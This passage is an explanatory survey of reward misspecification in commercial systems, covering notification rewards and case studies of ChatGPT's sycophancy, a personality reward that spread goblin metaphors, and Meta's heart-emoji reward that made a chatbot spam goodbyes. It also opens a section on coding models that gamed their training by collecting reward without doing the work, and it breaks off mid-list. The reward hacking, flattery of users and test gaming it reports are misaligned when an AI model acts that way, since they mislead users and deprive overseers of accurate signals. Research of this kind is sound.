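# Reward misspecification incidents in commercial reinforcement learning systems

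## Reward misspecification and what counts as an incident

Reward misspecification is a gap between the number that a learning system maximises and the outcome that people want from it, such that raising the number can make the outcome worse. The term comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward, and its present actions can affect the situations it meets later. Companies use RL and simpler related methods to recommend videos, time notifications, set prices, bid for advertising, run cooling plants and train chatbots. For each of these products, someone had to choose a number to represent what the company, its users or the public want. The number is usually a reasonable choice, but problems arise when the system raises it in a way that the designers did not anticipate and would not have approved. Well-documented commercial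 cases are rarer than the fame of the subject suggests, and many are hard to classify.

### A reward for phone notifications

When a friend posts something or a job appears, a social network's app can send the user a phone notification or hold it back. The system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose, based on data such as how many notifications it has sent that day and when the user last opened the app. The *reward* is the number that scores each choice by what follows. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over days or weeks as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for a little less than early ones.

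A *bandit* is a simpler learner. It also tries options and sees the reward of the one it picked, but it treats each decision as if it had no effect on later ones. Earlier notifications do affect how users respond to later ones, since a user who got six dull alerts this morning may ignore the seventh or turn alerts off.

What the company presumably wants is people who find the app worth having and who stay. No server logs that. Servers log clicks, visits and alerts sent, and a measurable quantity of this sort, standing in for the outcome the company is after, is a *proxy*. Production systems commonly blend several proxies into one weighted sum:

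R = w·M

Here M is a list of business metrics, w is a list of weights that people choose, and the dot means that each metric is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2019) explains that Facebook's RL platform stores M in its logs and takes w from the engineer at training time, so an engineer can try a new reward by editing a few numbers. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes LinkedIn's version, which has three metrics: visits to the site between one decision and the next, a click on the notification, and minus one for every notification sent. The penalty is meant to protect a *guardrail metric*, a measure that the company is not trying to improve but will not allow to get worse. Without the penalty, a policy trained to increase visits would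 tend to send every notification.

Suppose two policies produce the following results per user per week. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Visits | Clicks | Notifications sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Eager | 7 | 3 | 20 |

If a visit and a click each add 1 to the reward and each notification subtracts 0.2, the sparing policy scores 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 and the eager one 7 + 3 − 4 = 6, so training favours the sparing policy. If the penalty is halved to 0.1, the sparing policy scores 7.5 and the eager one 8, so training favours the eager policy, although the users and both policies are unchanged. The switch happens at a penalty of 2/15, or about 0.13, because the eager policy gains one visit and one click for fifteen extra notifications. Keeping the penalty at 0.2 and raising the weight on visits above 2 also makes training favour the eager policy. LinkedIn's engineers trained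 policies with four different weights on visits, ten times each, and saw in their own data that heavier weights led to policies that sent more notifications.

Nobody can look up whether the reward should subtract a tenth of a visit or a fifth for each interruption. Prabhakar and colleagues take their starting weights from earlier experiments and from statistical analyses that link each metric to the company's long-term goals. They then train a set of policies with different weights and compare them by *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data logged under older policies to estimate how a new one would perform. They run the promising candidates in an *A/B test*, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product on live users. The procedure is careful, but the choice of weights still depends on a judgement about what people's attention is worth.

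The invented example can go wrong in a second way. Suppose that each month 1% of users permanently turn off notifications under the sparing policy, and 5% do under the eager one. M doesn't include these opt-outs, so the weights can reflect them only indirectly, through the penalty for sending. With the lower penalty, the eager policy earns more reward while losing more of the audience the company hoped to keep. If V is the value the company cares about, then R(eager) > R(sparing) but V(eager) < V(sparing). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues that covers this possibility, in which a reward is hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward. The book adds that most practical rewards are hackable to some degree by that standard.

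*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns reward through such a gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, distinguishes between exploiting a learned reward, gaming visible test cases, tampering with the environment a program runs in, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It advises against combining these into a single rate. The eager policy is a mild case of neglect.

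### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) give the most useful classification of these gaps in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards in simulated environments and found that five led to worse results on the true objective. They distinguish three kinds of flaw and illustrate them with road traffic, where the city wants short commutes and, to limit emissions, little acceleration.

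*Misweighting* means that the reward includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights. In the traffic case, the penalty on acceleration is too small. In the commercial case, the notification penalty was 0.1 when it should have been 0.2.

In an *ontological* misspecification, the reward measures a different concept from the one the designer meant. Average vehicle speed seems a fair substitute for commute time, but raising it does not always shorten commutes. For recommender systems, Pan and colleagues point out that a user's well-being is hard to measure, so engineers use click-through rates or watch time instead. Similarly, if the model that scores a chatbot's answers associates length with quality, training produces long answers.

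A reward has a *scope* misspecification when it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion into side streets. In commercial systems, the problem is often too short a time. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that one of YouTube's RL recommenders learned from rewards over a horizon of 4 to 10 hours. That may be a sensible engineering choice, but if a recommendation leaves a viewer fed up with the site a month later, the reward does not include that effect.

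Each kind needs a different repair. Engineers can correct a weight in an afternoon once they know it is wrong. Correcting a concept requires a new measurement, such as a user survey, and widening the scope requires longer and more expensive experiments. The boundaries between the kinds are not sharp. The example above, in which users switch off notifications, could be a case of a wrong concept (measuring visits instead of loyalty) or a wrong scope (measuring over a week instead of a year).

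### Misspecified for whom?

So far the standard has been what the company wants, but a reward can serve the company well and still harm other people. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) use *direct alignment* to mean consistency between a system's goals and its operator's, and *social alignment* to mean consistency with the goals of society, including everybody the system affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommender that maximises engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. In one version, this dismays Mark, who had given the system too narrow a goal, so direct alignment has failed. In the other, he learns of the polarisation and does not change course. The system has done what he wanted, but social alignment has failed.

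The code, the reward and the effect on users are the same in both versions. Only Mark's attitude differs, and outsiders cannot observe it. An audit may establish how a feed affects its readers, but establishing what the company intended takes internal documents or testimony. The classification can also change over time, from engineering mistake to business decision, if the company discovers a side effect and keeps the reward anyway.

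Pricing is the clearest case of a purely social failure. Suppose the algorithms of several sellers learn to hold a *supracompetitive price*, one above the level that competing sellers would reach if each responded only to the present market. Each algorithm maximises profit, as its seller wants, so the reward fully matches the company's aim. The harm falls on customers, who pay more. In other cases the harm passes through third parties. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes a news recommender that optimises for clicks and so gives editors a motive to write clickbait headlines. The reward has no term for the quality of headlines, and its designers treated the supply of articles as given.

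Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that society does not have a single set of preferences. People agree on how to rank some outcomes and disagree about others, so a system clearly violates social alignment only when it goes against broad agreement. Colluding against customers meets that test, but taking customers from a rival does not, because most societies accept competition even though the rival suffers. A feed that favours angry posts is harder to judge, since some readers want them. Anyone who calls its reward misspecified ought to name the standard they are using, such as the users' own survey answers or a legal duty towards children.

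### Which cases qualify

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 and adopted a broad working definition that includes both harmful events and near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, is similarly broad. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, its editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and they record public allegations without ruling on each factual claim. This policy suits an archive, but studying whether and how rewards go wrong in commercial products requires a narrower filter. Its four main conditions are a learner that optimises, a commercial product, a documented source, and a fault traceable to the reward.

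The requirement of a learner excludes many systems that rank content or set prices. Before it adopted RL, Facebook filtered notifications with *supervised learning*, in which models learn from past examples to make predictions, here the chance of a click or a "meaningful interaction". According to Gauci and colleagues, the system combined these predictions into a score such as weight₁ × P(event₁) + weight₂ × P(event₂). This score has almost the same form as R = w·M, but people set the weights, and the system applied the formula to one notification at a time, without trying out actions and learning from the results. Much *engagement ranking*, which orders content by predicted clicks, watch time, replies and similar behaviour, works this way. A fixed pricing rule, such as "match the cheapest rival, less one percent", involves no learning at all.

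Many of the best-known "RL failures" in business are failures of hand-weighted rankers or fixed rules. They still provide evidence about proxies and the people who choose them. A bad weight in a ranker can do as much damage as a bad weight in a reward, and when staff keep adjusting the weights to improve an A/B test result, the company may optimize a faulty metric much as an algorithm would. But these cases cannot show that a learner discovered an exploit by itself, so the record should include them as comparisons and label them separately.

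Some systems are borderline cases. Before LinkedIn's notification system used RL, it relied on supervised predictions of visits and clicks, but an automated search in live tests set the threshold for sending. Chatbot training has features of both RL and bandits. Rawat describes the training of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, as a single-step bandit in which the model writes one response to a prompt, a reward model fitted to human comparisons scores it, and the episode ends. The algorithm nevertheless comes from RL. Bandits and RL systems both optimise a reward, so both are within this report's scope.

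The most famous example of reward hacking does not meet the second condition, because it did not involve a commercial product. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, with the game score as its reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that pursuing a high score would lead the agent to finish the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

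The boat race involves a learner, a first-hand source and a fault that plainly lies in the reward. But the game was part of an internal research benchmark, with no customers and nobody who stood to lose anything. The AI Incident Database lists the episode as *Incident 65*, with OpenAI entered as developer, deployer and harmed party. The case proves that the mechanism is real, but it can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour would get through the A/B tests, guardrail metrics and staged launches that precede a live product. The same is true of the other game-playing and simulated-robot examples that circulate alongside it.

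A case needs a checkable record: a company's own account, an engineering paper, a court file, an audit with a stated method, or a dataset. Press reports can lead to such records but rarely specify the reward.

Traceability is the hardest condition to meet, because products also misbehave due to bugs, stale data, bad forecasts and hostile users. A company can lose money through an algorithm even if the reward was correct. The best evidence that the reward caused a behaviour is that the behaviour stops when the reward is changed. Similarly, *EvalSafetyGap* says that a report of reward hacking should state whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. Where nobody has run that check, often the only evidence is weaker, consisting of a documented reward formula and behaviour that the formula would predict.

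A case that meets all four conditions is an *incident* if the misspecified reward changed what a live product did to its users or to a market. It is a *near-miss* if the company caught the fault in development, in a limited test or before it did notable harm. This near-miss category is broader than the archive's "near harm", which requires that something outside the system prevented the damage. Atherton and McGregor would usually exclude, for example, a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The broader category is more useful for studying rewards. If an A/B test stops a bad policy at one percent of users, the case still shows how the reward failed and which safeguard worked.

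### How much reinforcement learning companies use

The number of possible incidents depends on how many such systems there are. Rawat looked for deployed RL systems and concluded that they are rare and that few are adequately documented. Rawat counted a deployment as confirmed only if there was a record of what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what guardrails it had and how its effect was measured. Many papers that advertise "real-world" results reported only simulations or backtests on historical data. The summary table of confirmed deployments lists eleven representative systems in nine domains. Nearly all come from a few very large technology companies and AI laboratories, including Google, Meta, Alibaba, DiDi and OpenAI. The only operator outside the technology industry is a budget hotel chain.

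In most of these systems, the learner controls very little. YouTube's policy suggested some of the candidate videos, and a separate model built the page. Meta's training adjusted about two dozen parameters in an existing bidding formula. At DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, RL supplies one term in the calculation that matches drivers to passengers. In a trial in two commercial buildings, RL chose the targets for the cooling equipment, and a *fallback controller*, the older and trusted control rule, would take over whenever the learned one found no safe action.

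The gains are correspondingly small, "typically about one or two percent" over the system already in place. Rawat's own cases include larger gains, such as energy savings of 9 and 13 percent in the two buildings and an 11.8 percent rise in revenue per available room at five hotels, but those were pilots. Reported gains in simulations and backtests, which have no live control group, range from tens of percent to more than a hundred.

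Using reinforcement learning to control only a small part of an older system limits the damage a bad reward can do. But a one percent effect is detectable only in a very large experiment, and a loss of the same size in something the company does not measure would probably go unnoticed.

Rawat's list is best read as a minimum. The field chapter excludes games, robotics and most language-model training, and companies have no obligation to publish. Rawat's table also omits a published system, LinkedIn's notification policy. That policy decides whether to send or hold each notification using conservative Q-learning, a method that learns from old logs and lowers its value estimates for actions the logs do not cover. Prabhakar and colleagues report that LinkedIn had extended the policy to all users by 2022, yet the survey states that no confirmed production system uses the method as an unconstrained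 standalone controller.

### Kinds of evidence

The information available about a case depends on who documented it and why. LinkedIn's paper, for instance, gives the full reward formula but omits the values from its chart axes to protect sensitive information.

| Kind of evidence | What it shows best | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Company post-mortem | The cause, as seen by people with access to the reward and the logs | Appears mostly when users have already noticed the fault; the company controls the account |
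| Engineering paper | The reward formula and the results of live tests | Companies publish successes; failures surface as asides |
| Court records and internal documents | What staff knew and what the company wanted | Lawyers select them to win a case; technical detail is thin |
| Outside audit or field experiment | Effects on real users | Auditors rarely see the reward, so the cause stays uncertain |
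| Simulation | How a learner behaves under a fully known reward | Simplified users and markets; results can hinge on the chosen settings |
| Market data | Prices and outcomes at full scale | Researchers often have to infer which firms use which algorithm |
| Controlled experiment | Cause and effect, with the true aim measured separately | Researchers often build the flaw in, so frequency in real products remains unknown |

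## Company post-mortems: chatbots rewarded for what users and raters like

OpenAI has published two unusually detailed accounts of rewards that went wrong in ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update made the chatbot flatter its users. From November 2025, successive models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. Each time, the company investigated its training process and named a reward signal as a cause. Neither account includes a controlled comparison of models trained with and without that signal, but engineers at Meta have published one for a similar reward.

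### How several signals become one reward

A company that builds a chatbot starts with a model that has learned to predict text. It then trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Finally, it applies RL, using a set of reward signals to score each response.

Some signals check whether an answer is correct or safe. Others estimate what people like, and these usually come from a reward model, a second network trained to score responses. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a standard recipe that Meta uses for its social chatbots. Paid raters compare two responses to the same conversation, and engineers fit a scoring function r by minimising

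loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the conversation so far, y₁ is the response the rater preferred, y₂ is the other response, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. Feedback such as a thumbs-up applies to a single response, so engineers train a classifier to estimate the probability that a user will give it.

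OpenAI has not published its signals, their weights or how it combines them, but a weighted sum like the one for notifications illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a candid answer leads a flattering one by 0.20 on the main signal, and engineers are considering three changes to training, each of which happens to favour the flattering answer by 0.08. (The numbers are invented.) The candid answer still wins with any one or two of the changes, but the flattering answer wins by 0.04 with all three, so an engineer who tested each change alone would not find the problem.

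### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

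A thumbs-up records how a user felt about an answer when they read it. Someone who asks about a business plan can click it long before finding out whether the plan works. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. By that account the reward covered too short a period, whereas the longer post describes reward signals that were weighted wrongly. One could also argue that approval was the wrong thing to reward from the start. The diagnosis affects the repair, since giving thumbs-up clicks less weight would not make them a better measure of whether the advice was good.

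The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it made a quick, partial fix by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began fully restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

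The update had already been through several checks.

| Check before launch | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including those that tested behaviour |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Those who tried the model seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions by in-house experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Concentrated on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health |
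| Evaluation for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault. It counted thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, which was much the same thing as the new reward measured, so a model trained on that reward would tend to do well. The expert testers were the only check that used a different kind of evidence, and OpenAI launched despite their unease because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision. In the commentary *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the first account thin, singled out that choice as the biggest mistake.

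Reporters have since added details that OpenAI left out of its account and contradicted one part of it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that a version known internally as HH stood out among a handful of candidates in A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI's post lists "usage patterns" among its test metrics but does not mention daily return. Choosing the candidate that scores best on such a metric is itself a round of optimisation, in addition to training on a reward.

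OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem before the launch. Both statements could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test record, but they leave different impressions of what the company knew.

OpenAI's two accounts also leave it unclear how new the user-feedback reward was. Willison took the longer post to mean that OpenAI had not used thumbs data in this way before, but in the shorter one OpenAI presents such signals as a regular part of training. In a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, people involved in the training said that GPT-4o had learned largely from head-to-head comparisons shown to users millions of times a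 day, and that some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

If that is right, returning to an earlier version of GPT-4o would have removed only the worst of the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG, the March version that the company restored. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

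The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The count does not establish that any particular reward caused these crises. The cases extend well beyond the few days in April when HH was live, so the rollback date is a poor guide to when the risk ended.

### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

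OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, try an opt-in trial phase for some updates, and announce subtle changes along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself and gave no base rate for the A/B tests. If similar graders supplied both the reward and the evaluation, some of the improvement could also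 reflect flattery that the graders don't recognise.

In October OpenAI released an update developed with input from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour when users were in distress. OpenAI also added an evaluation for emotional reliance, which in May it had been researching but not testing for before launches. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

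The promise to block launches is harder to check, because a launch that a company cancels leaves no public record. OpenAI still had commercial reasons to make its chatbot agreeable. Some users found GPT-5 cold. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's announcement that it was making the model warmer, with touches such as "Good question", and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, which suggests that staff now ran such tests. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Associated Press' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT* (2025) reports that in December Altman asked for more work on speed, reliability and personalisation. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI considered users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when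 it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025 even though its own test showed that the model was more sycophantic than Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes RL on style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, with other AI models acting as the reward models. In blind comparisons on live traffic, users preferred the new version to the old one 64.78% of the time. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), issued the same day, shows the rate of sycophancy rising from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 and 0.23 for the two versions of Grok 4.1. The test measures how often a model gives in when a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. xAI says it had trained the model to be less sycophantic, but does not explain the increase. The new personality rewards are an obvious possible cause, but neither document isolates their effect.

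More recent evidence on the whole industry is mixed and mostly second-hand. Willison quotes a 2026 finding by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, that 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships contained sycophantic behaviour. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions, so a low overall rate can hide high rates on the subjects where people are most exposed. *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More*, a Russian press report by Vladimir Gubailovsky, describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models change over time. Almost half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including sycophancy.

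### The "Nerdy" reward and the goblins

The second case did little harm, which may be why OpenAI could be more open about it. ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities. In the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", OpenAI told the model to be playful and to use language to undercut pretension. OpenAI trained this personality with a separate reward signal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how that signal came to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins.

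The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so staff counted its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the count. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find the level alarming and took no further action.

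With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase. A second analysis found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". By these figures, Nerdy responses contained, on average, almost 80 times as many mentions of the word as other responses.

The system prompt alone could have explained that, since a model told to be playful will use playful words, so OpenAI looked at the reward. Engineers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect outputs from RL training and compare those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward scored the outputs with creatures higher. That figure does not measure the size of the bonus, but the bonus did not need to be large, because RL applies it over a great many responses.

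The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. One likely reason is that a single network produces all the personalities, so training that makes a metaphor more probable after one prompt alters parameters that the model also uses after every other prompt. If the frequency doubles in both conditions, it remains far lower outside the Nerdy personality, but 97.5% of responses come from outside that personality.

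The habit could then outlive the model that had acquired it, by a route that OpenAI sets out in five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the responses that the model writes during training.
4. Engineers reuse some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples to use the word still more readily.

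From the fourth step on, the habit no longer depends on the reward, because a model that imitates the examples will also pick up the goblins in them. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and an unusual number that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

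OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added a written instruction for its use in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which bans mention of the creatures, including pigeons, unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

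### What an inside account can establish

Company post-mortems are valuable mainly because they can include evidence about causes that outsiders can't get. Outsiders noticed the goblins in ChatGPT's answers and could have counted them, but only OpenAI could compare how its reward had scored two responses to the same training task. That comparison is much stronger evidence about the cause than a count. Similarly, outsiders could see GPT-4o's flattery but not that OpenAI had added a new signal to the reward.

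Neither account, however, includes an *ablation*, an experiment that retrains the model with one ingredient removed and everything else unchanged. The GPT-4o rollback removed the thumbs signal, the memory changes and the fresher data together. The flattery then subsided, which shows that something in the update was responsible, but not which part. OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part", and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no clear evidence of a broad effect.

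The goblin account is more tightly argued but has a similar gap. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, but removing the prompt that elicited most of them would be expected to have that effect whatever the reward had done. GPT-5.5 is more informative because it shows the habit without the personality. However, its training began before anyone had identified the faulty reward, and OpenAI does not state whether that reward was still active. The reused examples may have carried the habit over, or the old reward may have produced it again. A model trained from the start on filtered data and without the reward would help distinguish these explanations.

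Companies also choose which faults to explain. OpenAI wrote about HH after a public outcry, but it published no comparable account of GG, which remained the default model for months. The goblins made a good story and did little harm to the company's reputation. These two posts therefore cannot show how often rewards go wrong at OpenAI, and the absence of posts from other firms does not mean they have had fewer problems.

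### Meta's test of a reward for hearts

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's posts. The team trained three versions of the Meta AI chatbot that differed only in the weight on one signal, the predicted probability that a user would respond to a message with a heart emoji. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but this correlation does not show that earning more hearts would make users more likely to return.

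All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Each then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received, against baseline | Helpfulness score, against baseline | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a clear example of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have received one, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when a user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The largest gains in hearts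 came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Because only the weight changed, the experiment gives stronger causal evidence than OpenAI had that adding a modest amount of user approval to a chatbot's reward changes its personality and can make it less helpful, even when the other signals stay in place. It does not reproduce the GPT-4o case, because Han and colleagues measured hearts and tone, not whether the model endorsed bad ideas. They did find that their heart predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. They caught the behaviour in a limited test, so it counts as a near-miss. Their remedy was to try several weights and prefer the moderate one. They also suggested rewarding hearts only in responses that had already scored well on helpfulness, but left that for later work.

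### Chatbots trained for engagement

Engagement is a proxy for the usefulness that general assistants such as ChatGPT are supposed to provide, but it can be the declared goal of companion and character chatbots. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, described the measurement problem in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). Companies in this business usually want to raise retention, such as the share of users who come back on the thirtieth day. Measuring that takes at least thirty days, during which the same users must stay with the same chatbot. Conversation length, star ratings and the number of times users ask for a different response are tempting substitutes because they are available much sooner.

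Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger are the best-documented recent case. Nie and colleagues say they aimed to raise engagement *breadth*, the average share of periods in which a user engages at all, and engagement *depth*, the average amount of engagement among those who do. Neither can serve directly as a training reward, so the team trained mainly on the preferences of paid raters, who judged which responses were more engaging. The team then ran a seven-day A/B test on each new version. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch in July 2024 improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

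Version 12 was the exception. Meta's reward model scored its responses above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In live use, engagement breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also jumped. The team concluded that training had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model scored highly but unreliably. It now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and tries to keep both below 65%. The three later versions stayed within that limit and engagement rose again, although the team had also changed its data and its instructions to raters.

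Nie and colleagues also tried using predicted user reactions as rewards, but decided against using them directly in RL. Like Han's team, they found that people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and they linked this to the flattery in ChatGPT. Users also rarely reward a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer later, so a model trained on this feedback learns to give a long answer immediately. Meta now uses these predictions only to help choose examples for fine-tuning.

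In one experiment relevant to the goblins, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model saw, so that it could not favour emojis, and continued training. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps. They attribute this to the model imitating emojis in the earlier turns of the conversations used as prompts. Correcting a reward may therefore not be enough if the training material still contains examples of the unwanted behaviour.

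Meta caught the problem with version 12 because that version failed to raise engagement, which was Meta's goal. A version that raised engagement by flattering lonely users would have passed the same test. The paper's main response metrics cover refusals, preachiness, formatting, repetition and obedience to a character's instructions, but not sycophancy or emotional dependence. They also include positive sentiment, which rose from about 45% to 60% of responses, and the paper counts this rise as an improvement. Meta screened for unsafe content separately.

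OpenAI has begun to study whether more engagement is good for users. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The finding does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because people who are already struggling may talk to the chatbot more. But it weakens the assumption that a user who keeps coming back must be benefiting.

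## Company reports: coding agents and reasoning models that gamed their training

A computer can run a program and check the result, so rewards seem easier to write for programming than for conversation, but passing tests is still a proxy for software that does what people need. In 2025 and 2026, several developers reported coding and reasoning models that collected the reward without doing the work. The most informative account comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI and trains its model partly on interactions with live customers. Cursor has described two faults and the changes it made to correct them.

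### Training Composer on live users

Developers usually train coding models in simulation, where the model works on a copy of a codebase and automatic tests or other graders score the result. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the main weakness of this method is that the person using a computer is much harder to simulate than the computer. The post describes how Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on what happens when customers use it.

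Each cycle starts with the current *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model. While customers work with it, the editor records how they respond. Cursor turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from these sessions into reward signals and uses them to update the model's parameters. It then tests the new checkpoint on a set of evaluations, including one built from its own engineers' coding sessions, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

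The cycle takes about five hours, so customers can get several new versions in a day. This speed keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour. LinkedIn trained its notification policy on old logs, but Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make Composer's training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The short cycle also means that a flawed behaviour, or the fix for it, can reach customers within hours.

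Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and reported three changes:

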